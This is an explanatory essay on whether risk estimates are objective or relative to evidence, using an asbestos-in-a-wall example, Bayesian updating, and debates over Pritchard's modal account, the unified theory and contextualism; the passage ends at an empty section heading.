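# Are risk estimates objective or relative to evidence, and how should new evaluations change them?

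## What does a risk estimate say?

A risk estimate is a judgement about how likely something unwanted is, such as a plane crashing or a patient having a disease. It can be given as a percentage, as odds, or in words like "low" and "negligible". Philosophers disagree about what makes such an estimate true. Some hold that the size of a risk is a fact about the world, whether or not anyone has discovered it. Others hold that a risk is always relative to someone's evidence, so the same outcome can carry a high risk on one body of evidence and a low risk on another. The disagreement matters in practice when new evidence comes in and someone has to decide how to regard the old estimate.

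*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) describes someone who is about to drill into a wall in a 1970s house in Western Australia and wonders about the risk that the wall contains asbestos. Suppose she puts the risk at 30%. The wall was built decades ago and either contains asbestos or doesn't, and no inspection would find a state in between. This raises the question of what the 30% describes.

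### Five uses of "risk"

Part of the trouble is the word itself. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, separates five common technical uses and illustrates all of them with smoking:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is a risk for smokers.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is a health risk.
3. The probability of such an event. There is evidence that a smoker's risk of a shortened life is as high as 50%.
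4. The statistical expectation value of such events, which is their probability multiplied by a measure of how bad they would be. In this sense analysts can add up the total risk from smoking and rank it against other causes of harm.
5. The fact that someone is deciding with known probabilities. The figures for smoking-related diseases are good enough that choosing whether to smoke counts as a "decision under risk".

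Professional risk analysts mostly use "risk" to mean the expectation value, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This usage is fairly recent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces its entry into risk analysis to an influential 1975 study of reactor safety. It fits ordinary speech badly. Ebert and colleagues compare two things that might go wrong on a flight, a crash that kills everyone on board and a seat next to an irritating passenger. By the analysts' definition, the crash is plausibly the greater risk, but it would be misleading at best to tell a nervous traveller that there is a greater risk of crashing than of sitting next to someone irritating.

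The householder's 30% is a probability. From here on "risk" has that sense, and severity stays fixed unless a comparison expressly varies it.

The *risk event* is the unwanted possibility whose risk someone is judging. The word "event" is slightly loose, because people assess the risk of states of affairs, such as asbestos having been in a wall for fifty years, as readily as the risk of happenings. Ebert and colleagues mention jurors who consider the risk that the defendant is innocent, and a mountaineer who considers the risk that the snow is in poor condition. The 30% does not cover the activity of drilling. "Drilling into this wall is risky" is a further judgement, which also depends on how much dust the drill would raise and whether the person using it wears a mask.

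### Chance, evidential probability and credence

Saying that a risk is a probability only partly explains what a risk estimate means, because "probability" is ambiguous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability, and the wall's risk can be different under each.

A *chance* is a probability that belongs to a physical set-up, whatever anyone thinks about it. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and would have had the same probability if nobody had ever studied radium. If the builder of the wall took a board at random from a stack in which three in ten contained asbestos, the chance of an asbestos wall was 30% at that moment. But he nailed the board up long ago, and on the usual understanding of chance, a settled outcome has a chance of 1 or 0. So the chance that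 the wall contains asbestos is now 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

Risk scientists who speak of "objective risk" generally mean a frequency, such as the share of 1970s houses in the district with asbestos in their walls. A frequency is also a fact about the world, but it describes a group, and this wall belongs to many groups, including walls in 1970s houses, walls put up by the same builder, and bathroom walls. The share with asbestos may be 30% in one group and 60% in another.

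*Evidential probability* is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition, whatever anyone believes. If the householder's only relevant evidence is the decade of the house and a survey that found asbestos in three out of ten comparable walls, then the probability of asbestos on her evidence is 30%, whether or not the asbestos is there. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, whose account the encyclopedia sets out, distinguishes evidential probability from chance with the example of a proposed law of nature, which may be quite improbable on present evidence even though its chance of being true is 1. He also distinguishes it from belief, since there can be strong evidence against a hypothesis of which everyone is irrationally certain.

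Williamson's formal account starts with a distribution P, which gives each hypothesis a probability according to roughly how plausible it is in itself, before any investigation. The evidential probability of a hypothesis *h* is then P(*h* | *e*), its probability given the total evidence *e*. It is hard to say where P comes from, and some philosophers doubt that there are evidential probabilities at all. One old proposal is to spread probability evenly over the possibilities when nothing favours any of them, but the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. With the same evidence about the wall, the probability of asbestos is 50% if the possibilities are "asbestos" and "no asbestos", and 75% if they are white asbestos, brown asbestos, blue asbestos and no asbestos. The encyclopedia's example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's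 side is under half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether one spreads the probability evenly over length, face area or volume. A survey of comparable walls makes this problem much smaller but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to judge that the surveyed walls are comparable to this one.

*Credence* is a particular person's degree of confidence. A traditional way to measure it, which goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, uses betting prices. The householder's credence that the wall contains asbestos is 0.3 if 30 cents is the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if it does. A more careful version uses units of utility, because the value of a dollar varies from person to person. Credences can differ greatly from what the evidence supports. Her brother-in-law, who has drilled into dozens of old walls without worrying, may have a credence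 of 0.02 after hearing about the same survey.

Suppose the wall does contain asbestos. The chance that it does is 1, the evidential probability given the survey is 0.3, and the brother-in-law's credence is 0.02. These figures don't contradict one another. His credence is far lower than his evidence supports, but he describes his state of mind accurately when he says "I'm 2% confident."

### Two accounts of what makes the estimate true

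When the householder says "there's a 30% risk of asbestos", she could be trying to describe either the wall or what her evidence supports. Each reading corresponds to a philosophical position.

*Objectivism about risk* is the view that the size of a risk depends on facts about the world, not on anyone's evidence. On this view, if two people give different risk figures for the same wall at the same time, at most one of them is right.

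*Contextualism about risk* is the view that a risk claim is true or false relative to a body of evidence. If the speaker doesn't state which evidence she means, the context determines it. On this view, two people with different evidence can give different risk estimates for the same wall and both be right.

Ordinary usage gives some support to each side. The encyclopedia's entry on risk describes a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. The species has no poison, so it is natural to say that there is no risk of poisoning, whatever she knows. But people also say "given our evidence, the risk of a plane crash is very low", and they usually drop "given our evidence" without seeming to change the subject. Ebert and colleagues incline towards contextualism. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard is an objectivist. On his modal account, a risk is higher the less the actual world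 would have to change for the risk event to happen. Their dispute led to a further paper, *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023), on the general question of whether risk is objective or varies with perspective.

Under contextualism, a risk claim can be false even if the speaker sincerely believes it, so risk is not a matter of opinion. If the householder's evidence supports the presence of asbestos to degree 0.3, then her brother-in-law's estimate of 2%, based on the same evidence, is false.

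### What a test does to the figure

The householder decides to chip off a sample and send it to a laboratory. Suppose the test comes back positive for 90% of walls that contain asbestos (the sample sometimes misses it) and for 5% of walls that don't. What should she think when the result arrives?

She needs the idea of *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another. The standard definition is a ratio:

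P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

The probability that a fair die has landed 1, given that it has landed odd, is 1/3: the 1/6 for landing 1 divided by the 1/2 for landing odd. Counting cases makes the definition easier to see. *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* does this for a medical test by putting every patient with a positive result into an imaginary bag, sick and healthy together, and asking how probable it is that a patient drawn from the bag is sick. The same can be done with walls. Out of 1,000 walls like the householder's, with results in the proportions just given, the counts are:

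| | Positive test | Negative test | All walls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asbestos | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| No asbestos | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| All walls | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

If her result is negative, her wall is one of the 695 in the middle column, and 30 of those contain asbestos. If it is positive, her wall is one of 305, and 270 of those contain it.

*Bayes' rule* is the general form of this calculation. It takes the *prior*, which is the probability before the result, together with the probability of the result on each hypothesis, and yields the probability after the result:

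P(asbestos | result) = P(result | asbestos) × P(asbestos) / P(result)

The bottom line, P(result), adds up the two ways of getting that result, with asbestos and without. For the wall:

- Negative: (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.03 / 0.695, or about 4.3%.
- Positive: (0.90 × 0.30) / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.305, or about 88.5%.

After a negative result, the probability that a wall contains asbestos is only 4.3% here, even though the test misses 10% of asbestos walls. The risk is this low because most walls were clean to begin with and clean walls nearly always test negative. The 10% is the probability of a negative result given asbestos, and it is a mistake to read it as the probability of asbestos given a negative result.

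The prior matters just as much when the result is positive. Another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy page, *Examples, Tables, and Proof Sketches*, works through a drug test on a man picked at random from a population in which 3% use heroin. The test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. If he tests positive, the probability that he uses heroin is only about 23%, because the many non-users produce more false positives than the few users produce true ones. Likewise, if the survey had found asbestos in 3% of comparable walls instead of 30%, the probability of asbestos in the householder's wall after a positive result from the same laboratory would have been about 36%, not 88.5%.

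On Monday, before she posted the sample, she could already have worked out from the survey "4.3% if negative, 88.5% if positive", and that the probability of a negative result was 69.5% and of a positive one 30.5%. The average of the two possible answers, weighted by those probabilities, is 30%, the figure she started from. Bayesians, who treat learning as the revision of probabilities, have a rule for updating when the result arrives, called *conditioning*: someone who becomes certain of a piece of evidence, and of nothing stronger, should adopt as her new probability the one she previously had conditional on that evidence. On Thursday she becomes certain that the test was negative, but not that the wall is clean, so her new probability is 4.3% rather than zero.

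The 4.3% is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. Hansson points out that probabilities are hardly ever known with certainty outside textbook cases like dice and coins, so treating one as known is a simplifying choice. Failure rates for a component with a long, well-documented record can reasonably be treated as known, but experts' estimates for a new type of component need continual revision. Similarly, a laboratory that has tested thousands of walls has stronger grounds for its 90% and 5% than a laboratory with a new method.

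By Thursday, the householder has used Bayes' rule to revise her estimate from 30% to about 4%, but the rule doesn't settle whether the risk itself has changed. She could also have lowered her estimate by paying a contractor to replace the old wall with new board. The laboratory's letter left the wall as it was, so it may have lowered the risk or only informed her about a risk that had been the same all along. On Monday she told her brother-in-law that the risk was 30%. She may have been mistaken and now owe him a correction, or she may have been right on both days, with different numbers. Objectivists and contextualists disagree about both what lowers a risk and whether a revised estimate was wrong when someone made it.

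## Could a risk be a fact about the world, whatever anyone knows?

An objectivist has to say which fact about the world makes a risk high or low. One candidate is chance, so that the risk of asbestos in a wall is the chance that it is there. Another, from Pritchard's modal account, is how little the world would have to change for the risk event to happen. On either proposal, the householder's survey and laboratory letter help her find out how great the risk is, but its size doesn't depend on them.

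### Risk as chance

Most theories of chance identify it with a frequency, such as the share of comparable walls with asbestos, or with a *propensity*. A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, much as a glass tends to shatter when it hits a stone floor. The philosopher Karl Popper developed the propensity theory in the 1950s to make sense of probabilities for single events in quantum physics. A radium atom decays at most once, so its own history gives no useful frequency, but physicists still give it a definite probability of decaying this year.

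Frequencies face the *reference class problem*. The wall belongs to many classes with different shares of asbestos, and an objectivist needs a reason to call one of those shares the risk for this wall. Hans Reichenbach, a leading frequentist, recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But which classes have statistics depends on what people have counted. If the council surveyed bathroom walls next month, the figure for this wall could change under Reichenbach's rule although nothing had happened to the wall, which is what an objectivist wants to rule out. Dropping the demand for statistics doesn't help, because the narrowest class of all contains only this wall, so its frequency of asbestos is either 100% or zero.

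Propensities seem to avoid the need to choose a class, but describing the set-up involves a similar choice. Suppose again that the builder took a board from a stack in which three in ten contained asbestos. If we describe his act as taking a board at random from that stack, it had a 30% tendency to produce an asbestos wall. If we describe it as taking the top board, the tendency was either 100% or zero, because that board either contained asbestos or didn't. Both descriptions may be true of the same act.

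Propensities also run in only one direction. The laboratory's 90% could be a propensity, because it measures how strongly the test tends to come out positive on an asbestos wall. The householder's 4.3% runs the other way, from the letter to the wall, and a letter has no tendency to produce clean walls. Paul Humphreys raised this difficulty in the 1980s. It means that many valid conditional probabilities can't be propensities, including the 4.3% the householder needs.

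The biggest difficulty is that many things people call risks are already settled, so their chances can only be 0 or 1. Determinism would make this true of future events too. A process is *deterministic* if its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one outcome. If coin tosses are deterministic, then on a common view the chance of heads is already 0 or 1 when the coin leaves the thumb. Some philosophers defend chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world by describing the toss coarsely, without its exact speed and spin. They then have to explain why the coarse description fixes the chance when a more detailed one is also true. The radium atom is a clearer example of a chance between 0 and 1, since on the standard reading of quantum mechanics nothing settles in advance when it will decay.

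So if risk is chance, the risk of asbestos in the householder's wall has been either 100% or zero for fifty years, and it would be false to put it at 30% or call it low but not nil. An objectivist might answer that there is no risk here at all, because risks exist only while an outcome is open. Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, attributes a view of this kind to Hansson and disagrees, treating settled harms as borderline cases of maximum risk. The restriction also fits ordinary usage badly. Hirvelä (2024) points out in *Metaphysics of risk and luck* that a renovator who wonders about the risk of asbestos is asking what the wall contains now. Switching to a future event, such as breathing in asbestos dust from the wall, does not help much, because the chance of that still depends on the settled fact and is zero if the wall is clean.

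### Objective risk in ethics

Despite these problems, some moral questions seem to call for an objective notion of risk. Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* describes Beth, who has a heart condition that severe stress could make fatal. She never experiences such stress, the condition never affects her, and she never finds out about it. This is a *pure risk*, one that leads to no harm and that the potential victim doesn't know about. Philosophers disagree about whether a pure risk can itself be a harm. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that exposure to a risk is a harm in its own right.

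Beth's evidence gave her no particular reason to worry about her heart, so anyone who thinks she was in danger needs a notion of risk that doesn't depend on her evidence. That notion might not be chance, because if the course of her life was deterministic, the chance of fatal stress was zero all along.

A related dispute concerns *contractualism*, the moral theory on which an act is permissible only if one could justify it to each person it affects. Contractualists compare the complaints that individuals could make, but they disagree about how to weigh complaints against risky acts. The *ex ante* view discounts each complaint by the probability of the harm before the act. The *ex post* view considers how people actually fare. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a further option, "objective ex ante contractualism", which discounts complaints by objective risk instead of epistemic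 risk (the risk on someone's evidence).

Objective risk and risk relative to the evidence can differ greatly. Suppose a vaccine will kill one person in a million, and nobody can tell who. On the evidence, each person's complaint has a millionth of the weight of a complaint against certain death. But if the person who will die has an undetected gene that makes the reaction certain, her objective risk is 100% and everyone else's is zero, so on the objective view her complaint keeps its full weight. Discounting by objective risk here gives the same result as not discounting, which brings the objective view close to the ex post view it was meant to replace. The objective view may still be the right view of what one could justify to her, but health officials who have to decide on the programme before anyone has found the gene can't use it to work out her complaint.

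Rights raise the same issue. Many philosophers think that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, and attempts to spell out that right have led to a series of puzzles. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, looks for the solution in the nature of risk, whereas earlier writers mostly looked to the nature of rights.

### Pritchard's modal account

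Pritchard starts from events that are improbable but still seem dangerous. If everyone had to enter a lottery whose organisers killed the winner, and there were enough tickets, any particular player would be very unlikely to die. Pritchard nevertheless judges that every player would be at high risk, because only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently for that player to win. Grossi notes that, on this view, the risk stays the same however many tickets there are.

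To state the account exactly, philosophers use *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. They order these worlds by how similar they are to the actual one, and a *close* world is one that differs from it very little. The modal account then has a short definition:

P is riskier than Q exactly when the nearest P-world (a world in which P is true) differs less from the actual world than the nearest Q-world does.

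Only the nearest world in which P is true counts, no matter how many others there are. In *A unified theory of risk*, Hirvelä and Paterson (2024) use an atom of uranium-238 to illustrate how far this account departs from chance. The odds against the atom decaying within the next year are billions to one, but the decay is spontaneous, so a world in which it happens is extremely close to ours. The account also fits Beth's case, because even if her life was deterministic, a world in which she suffers severe stress may differ only slightly from the actual one.

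Pritchard's main argument compares two bombs hidden in a populated area. Bomb 1 will go off only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery, and the odds of that are about 1 in 14 million. Bomb 2 will go off only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen of England spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds of all three happening are also 1 in 14 million. If risk is probability, the bombs are equally risky, but Pritchard judges that the first is clearly riskier and that anyone who had to choose should prefer the second.

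Ebert and colleagues put the two cases to 105 people in the UK without a background in philosophy. Bomb 2 was preferred by 55 and Bomb 1 by 17, while 33 had no clear preference. When asked which bomb had the higher risk of going off, most said the risks were equal, and only about one in three chose Bomb 1. Even among the 55 who preferred Bomb 2, 38% judged the risks equal. Pritchard is therefore right about what people tend to prefer, but their preference is poor evidence of how they judge the risk. However, the sample was small, and participants could see both questions while answering either, which may have affected how well their answers matched.

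People might prefer Bomb 2 for reasons unrelated to modal closeness. A lottery draw is easier to imagine than the Queen speaking Polish, and psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the probability of things they can easily imagine. People may also disbelieve the stipulated odds. Ebert and colleagues asked a bookmaker for odds on Newport County being drawn against Manchester City in the FA Cup and winning by at least ten goals, and were quoted 5,000 to 1. Three independent events at roughly those odds would all happen about once in 125 billion times. Someone who tacitly assumes a figure like that instead of 1 in 14 million will prefer Bomb 2 because they think it is less likely to go off.

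Hirvelä and Paterson reply that mental shortcuts of this kind usually operate when people don't know the relevant facts, whereas here everyone knows that the probabilities are equal. That is a fair answer to the point about imagination, but it's weaker against the suggestion that people don't believe the figure, since people can be told a probability without accepting it.

*Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (Smith 2026) offers a better case for the modal account. Someone takes a revolver at random from a huge pile that contains only one bullet, spins the cylinder, aims at an innocent person's head and pulls the trigger. With enough revolvers, the probability of a death could be as low as it is in everyday driving, but the act still seems utterly reckless. Smith's natural explanation is that the victim is at high risk, because the bullet could just as easily have been in that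 chamber as in any other. Another explanation is that drivers have some reason to impose a small risk on others and the gunman has none. But Smith's case doesn't require anyone to accept a strange figure for the odds.

None of this shows that risk is objective, because someone can share Pritchard's judgement about the bombs and still think that risk is relative to evidence. Ebert and colleagues also describe a *normic* account, on which a risk is higher the more normal it would be, given the evidence, for the risk event to happen. An event is normal in this sense if it needs no special explanation. A particular set of lottery numbers needs none, while a Polish sentence from the Queen needs a good deal, so Bomb 1 is riskier on this account too.

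The modal account has more trouble with a third bomb, which goes off if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, at odds of roughly one in a billion. Ebert and colleagues find it intuitive that this bomb is less risky than Bomb 1, but six balls have to fall a certain way in both cases, so the modal risk is the same. They add that if the third bomb depended on only five numbers, the modal account would arguably make it riskier than Bomb 1, because fewer balls would have to land differently. Its odds would still work out to about 1 in 72 million. Bomb 1 is five times as likely to go off, so it would be very odd to choose it over the five-number bomb.

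### The asbestos objection

Ebert and colleagues base their main objection on the fact that no world can be more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself. If the wall contains asbestos, the closest world in which it does is the actual one, so the modal risk of asbestos is as high as a risk can be. That risk can therefore be low only if the wall contains no asbestos.

Suppose the householder reads her negative result and says that the risk is now low. On the modal account, her claim is false if the wall is one of the 30 asbestos walls among the 695 that test negative, because in that case the risk was at its maximum on both Monday and Thursday. If risk is evidential probability, her claim is true whatever is in the wall, because the survey and the test support a 4.3% probability of asbestos.

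Jurors would have the same trouble. Suppose two independent eyewitnesses identify the defendant. If he is guilty and the witnesses are honest and reliable, he is innocent only in distant worlds where both are lying or mistaken, so the risk that he is innocent is low. If he is innocent, that risk is maximal, even though the jury has heard the same testimony. The jurors can't judge the risk to be low without first deciding that he is guilty, which is what they were trying to work out.

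Those who raise the objection acknowledge that it applies only to judgments that a risk is low. One can judge that the modal risk of something is high without taking a view on whether it will happen. Any ticket in a fair lottery could easily win, so it has a high modal risk of winning whether or not it does. But people usually want to hear that the risk is low before drilling into a wall or boarding a plane.

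Pritchard replied in 2022 that the objection conflates the actual risk with an assessment of that risk relative to someone's information. The actual risk depends on what the world is like, including what is in the wall, while the householder's assessment depends on what she knows and can be reasonable even if it is wrong. In one case he discusses, a court relies on an eyewitness who, unknown to everyone, is prone to colour hallucinations. The actual risk of a wrong verdict is high, but the court reasonably judges it to be low. Pritchard sees nothing peculiar in this, since reasonable judgements about objective matters are sometimes false.

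This reply removes one complaint, since the modal account doesn't require anyone to know what is in the wall before forming a reasonable opinion about the risk. But Pritchard accepts that if there is asbestos in the wall, the actual risk of it is maximal.

Martin Smith, who co-wrote the original objection, took up that concession in 2023. Suppose someone advises the householder, "As long as there's no asbestos in any wall in the neighbourhood, go ahead and drill." The advice is sound but useless, because if she can't reasonably judge that her own wall is clean, she can't reasonably judge that every wall is, and if she can, she has no reason to care about the others. The advice "As long as the risk of asbestos is low, go ahead and drill" sounds much more sensible. But on the modal account, a low risk means that the wall contains no asbestos in the actual world or in any close one. The other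 close worlds are then like the other walls in the neighbourhood, so this advice would be useless for the same reason.

Distinguishing actual from assessed risk doesn't answer this argument, because the argument is already about what she can reasonably judge. The argument relies on the principle that someone who can reasonably judge one thing can also reasonably judge what obviously follows from it. That principle seems hard to deny for an inference as simple as the one from "the modal risk is low" to "there is no asbestos". Smith extends the argument to future events, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, provided there is already a truth about what the bank will do.

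The householder could say instead that the modal risk is *probably* low, but a low modal risk requires a clean wall, so her confidence in it shouldn't exceed 95.7%, the probability that the wall is clean. She would then be basing her decision on the evidential probability, and modal risk would add nothing. Pritchard suggests that one can rank worlds by one's information about the actual world as well as by the facts. Such a ranking might well help her, but it would differ between people with different information, so the risk it gives would be relative to evidence. Smith argues that risk is a relation between a proposition and a body of evidence, using the example of two gamblers, only one of whom has seen how a coin landed.

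### Accepting that truths are maximally risky

Grossi argues that every true proposition is maximally risky (setting aside how undesirable it is), though others find this claim embarrassing. One argument starts from safety. If someone shoots you, you weren't safe from being shot, however good your evidence was that nobody would. Grossi holds that you are safe from something exactly when it isn't risky, so whatever actually happens was risky. One can't assess modal risk without taking a stand on the facts, but if that is a fault, safety has it too, and hardly anyone wants to give up the notion of safety.

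Being safe isn't quite the same as being at low risk, as two sentences that Grossi considers show. "There's a low risk of asbestos, but there might be some" sounds fine, while "We're safe from asbestos, but there might be some" sounds confused. If calling a risk low were the same as claiming to be safe, the two should sound equally bad. People seem to talk about low risk when they can't vouch for safety.

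Grossi's other argument uses counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something were so. For example, a very bad jumper would fall into a stream if he tried to jump across it. If he does jump, there is a high risk that he falls in, even if he believes he is an excellent jumper. Grossi generalises this to the rule that whenever A is true, and B would be true if A were, there is a high risk of B. But A and B can be the same proposition, and any proposition would be true if it were true, so the rule implies that there is a high risk of everything that is true.

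Showing that all truths carry the *same* risk takes a further step. Suppose a letter bomber is at large, and he is Ted Kaczynski. A package would then be from the bomber if and only if it were from Kaczynski, so the risk that it's from the bomber must be the same as the risk that it's from Kaczynski. Grossi's general principle is that two propositions have the same risk if each would be true if the other were. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, any two truths meet this condition. So every truth has the same risk as a logical truth such as "the die lands on six or it doesn't", which has the highest risk possible.

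Grossi supports the rule about high risk with the example of John, who has lived for over a month in a house with nuclear waste under the garden. The radiation is strong enough to kill anyone who lives there that long. Clearly John is at high risk of dying from radiation, and it would be strange to add that there is a low risk of waste in the garden. But readers of the story already know about the waste. A contextualist can agree that both risks are high on the reader's evidence and still say that both are low on John's. The example does show that people readily judge someone to be at high risk because of facts he doesn't know.

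Grossi acknowledges that the counterfactual argument depends on explaining counterfactuals by the similarity of worlds. Some philosophers now prefer to explain them by conditional chance. The conclusion is also fairly modest, because Grossi is a pluralist who accepts a probabilistic notion of risk alongside the modal one. Grossi thinks the consequence seems absurd because people slip from modal to probabilistic reasoning, or from objective to evidential risk. Ebert and colleagues are also pluralists, but they accept the probabilistic and normic notions and reject the modal one. Even if modal risk is a legitimate notion, that doesn't answer Smith's argument that nobody can use a low modal risk to decide whether to drill.

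### Combining closeness and proportion

Hirvelä and Paterson object to having several notions of risk because a pluralist has to say which notion to use for a given event and how to calculate the risk of complex events that involve more than one notion. They also think the modal account fails, for reasons besides the wall example. Suppose a fair die lands on six. The risk of some other number was surely greater than the risk of a six, but the modal account reverses this because the six actually came up. Or suppose someone throws a six-sided die and a twelve-sided die and stands to lose money on each if it lands on one. The six-sided die is riskier, but if both dice land on one, the modal account gives them the same risk.

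Risks also don't add up on the modal account. The closest world in which P or Q is true is the closest P-world or the closest Q-world, whichever is nearer, so "P or Q" can never be riskier than the riskier of the two. In Hirvelä and Paterson's example, one man must buy a Big Mac if a die lands on six, and another must buy one if it lands on five or six. The second man's risk of losing is twice as great, but on the modal account the two bets are equally risky.

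Luck poses another problem for the modal account of risk. Hirvelä argues that the riskier a bad event was, the less bad luck was involved when it happened. On Pritchard's account of luck, an event is lucky or unlucky if it happens in the actual world but not in most of the closest worlds with the same starting conditions. The person killed by the lottery therefore had extraordinarily bad luck. But the modal risk of the death was also maximal, because it actually happened, and it seems impossible for an event to be both maximally risky and extraordinarily unlucky.

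The *unified theory* of Hirvelä and Paterson makes risk depend on how many worlds contain the risk event as well as on how close those worlds are. Each world gets a similarity score, which is 1 for the actual world and lower for worlds that differ from it more. The risk of P is then a ratio:

risk of P = total similarity of the worlds in which P is true / total similarity of all the worlds

In their example there are just five worlds, with similarity scores that add up to 3:

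| World | Similarity to the actual world | Share of the total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual | 1.0 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 23.3% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 23.3% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.3% |

If the wall contains asbestos only in the actual world, the risk of asbestos is 33.3%. If the actual wall is clean but there is asbestos in worlds 1, 2 and 3, the risk is 63.3%. So truth no longer guarantees maximal risk, and something false can be riskier than something true. With many more worlds, the actual world's share could be tiny, so the householder could call the risk low without implying that the wall is clean. Risks also add up properly, and a lottery with more possible outcomes carries less risk than one with fewer. If neither bomb goes off, Bomb 1 is still riskier than Bomb 2, because its explosion lies in closer worlds. If the improbable events involving the horse, the football team and the Queen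 all happened, Bomb 2 would be riskier, which Hirvelä and Paterson accept.

The actual world still has more influence than it should. Grossi notes that on the unified theory, betting on a number is slightly riskier just because the die landed on it. Most people would say that every number on a fair die is equally risky. Suppose there is one world for each face, and the five worlds where the die landed differently have a similarity of 0.9 to the actual world. Then the risk of the number that came up is 1/5.5, or about 18.2%, and the risk of every other number is about 16.4%.

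Smith raises a different worry, arguing that the unified theory is very similar to the probabilistic one and may be open to the same objections. If so, anyone who accepts those objections should reject both theories, and others have no reason to abandon the probabilistic one. Hirvelä and Paterson had already acknowledged that their risk scores obey the standard axioms of probability. They replied that their theory adds the constraint that closer worlds must receive more weight, and suggested treating this as a rule for assigning prior probabilities.

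That constraint may make little difference, as the pile of revolvers shows. If there are a million six-chamber revolvers, the bullet could be in any of six million chambers, and the worlds in which it is in one chamber or another are about equally close. The victim's death then gets a share of about one in six million, practically the same as its probability. The modal account made the risk high however large the pile was, but the unified theory does not. A large enough lottery would also reverse the ranking of the two bombs. Pritchard supposed that Bomb 1 would remain riskier however many outcomes its lottery had, but on the unified theory its risk keeps falling as the lottery grows and eventually drops below Bomb 2's.

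Smith prefers to repair the normic account. Hirvelä and Paterson say it has a similar fault, because it counts anything true in even one of the most normal worlds as maximally risky. Smith would extend the scale so that a risk is higher still if its *not* happening would need explaining. Someone who has just woken up behind drawn curtains has no reason to find either rain or dry weather abnormal. If she then hears what sounds like drops on the window and finds a soaked coat by the door, dry weather would need an explanation, so the normic risk of rain goes up. The same extension would help the modal account distinguish between truths by how much the world would have to change to make each one false. It wouldn't answer the asbestos objection, because every truth would still rank as riskier than every falsehood.

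The unified theory answers the asbestos objection as Ebert and colleagues first stated it. But the householder would have trouble working out the risk it assigns to her wall, because similarity scores measure distance from the actual world and she doesn't know whether her wall actually contains asbestos. If it does, other worlds with asbestos tend to be closer and the risk is higher. Hirvelä and Paterson accept that people with limited evidence have to make reasonable estimates of the risk, as they do with any objective fact. They also leave open which worlds to include in the calculation, and mention that these could be the worlds compatible with what someone knows. On that reading, the laboratory's letter could change the risk itself by ruling out some of the worlds.

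## If risk is relative to evidence, whose evidence is it?

If a letter from the laboratory can change the risk that a wall contains asbestos, then the risk depends on what somebody knows, and a contextualist has to say who that is. Ebert and colleagues propose that when a speaker doesn't mention any evidence, the context typically supplies her own.

On the contextualist account, "there's a low risk of asbestos" needs a body of evidence to be true or false, just as "it's raining" needs a place. Speakers rarely mention the place because everyone assumes it's where they are. "It's raining" can therefore be true when someone says it in Perth and false when someone else says it in Glasgow.

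This leaves open when a risk is low relative to some evidence. On the usual view, the risk is low when P is improbable given that evidence, but the normic account, described below, differs.

### Two gamblers and one coin

Martin Smith argues for this relational view in *An objection to the modal account of risk*. In his example, two gamblers, A and B, have bet on heads in a fair coin flip. A hasn't seen how the coin landed and says there is a high risk that it landed tails. B has seen it land heads and says there is no risk of that.

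Suppose risk were a property of the proposition alone, so that "the coin landed tails" had only one level of risk at any given time. Necessity is plausibly like this. If one person says gold is necessarily an element and another denies it, only one of them can be right, however good their reasons are. In the same way, only one of the two gamblers could be right about the risk that the coin landed tails.

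It is hard to believe that A is right rather than B, because B has better evidence. Anyone else who had bet on heads would ask B about the risk of tails. But if B is right because he has seen the result, then someone who knew everything would be right about every risk. That person would assign the maximum risk to everything true and the minimum to everything false, so being risky would be the same as being true.

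Smith concludes that risk is a relation between a proposition and a body of evidence, not a property of the proposition alone. A and B can then both be right, because the risk of tails is high relative to A's evidence and low relative to B's. It still makes sense to ask B, because he knows everything relevant that A knows and has also seen the coin, and people who use more evidence when they bet can expect to do better.

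An objectivist could still side with one of the gamblers. Pritchard's modal account favours A, since the coin could so easily have landed tails. But then B is wrong to say there is no risk of tails even though he can see the coin landed heads, which is awkward for a notion that is supposed to help people decide what to bet. If risk is chance, B is right, because the coin has landed and the chance of tails is now zero. On this view the risk was 50% before the flip, but A is talking about the risk now, when he still has to decide whether to keep his bet.

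*Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace, 2024) describes two neighbours who are about to drill into the walls of their 1970s houses. They have the same evidence about asbestos, but only one of the walls contains any. On the modal account, the risk is higher for that wall, although both neighbours ought to take the same precautions. O'Sullivan and Mace find it more natural to say that the risk is the same for both. Pritchard's distinction between actual and assessed risk can explain why the neighbours should act alike, but then the actual risk plays no part in their decision.

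### Why the result isn't a matter of opinion

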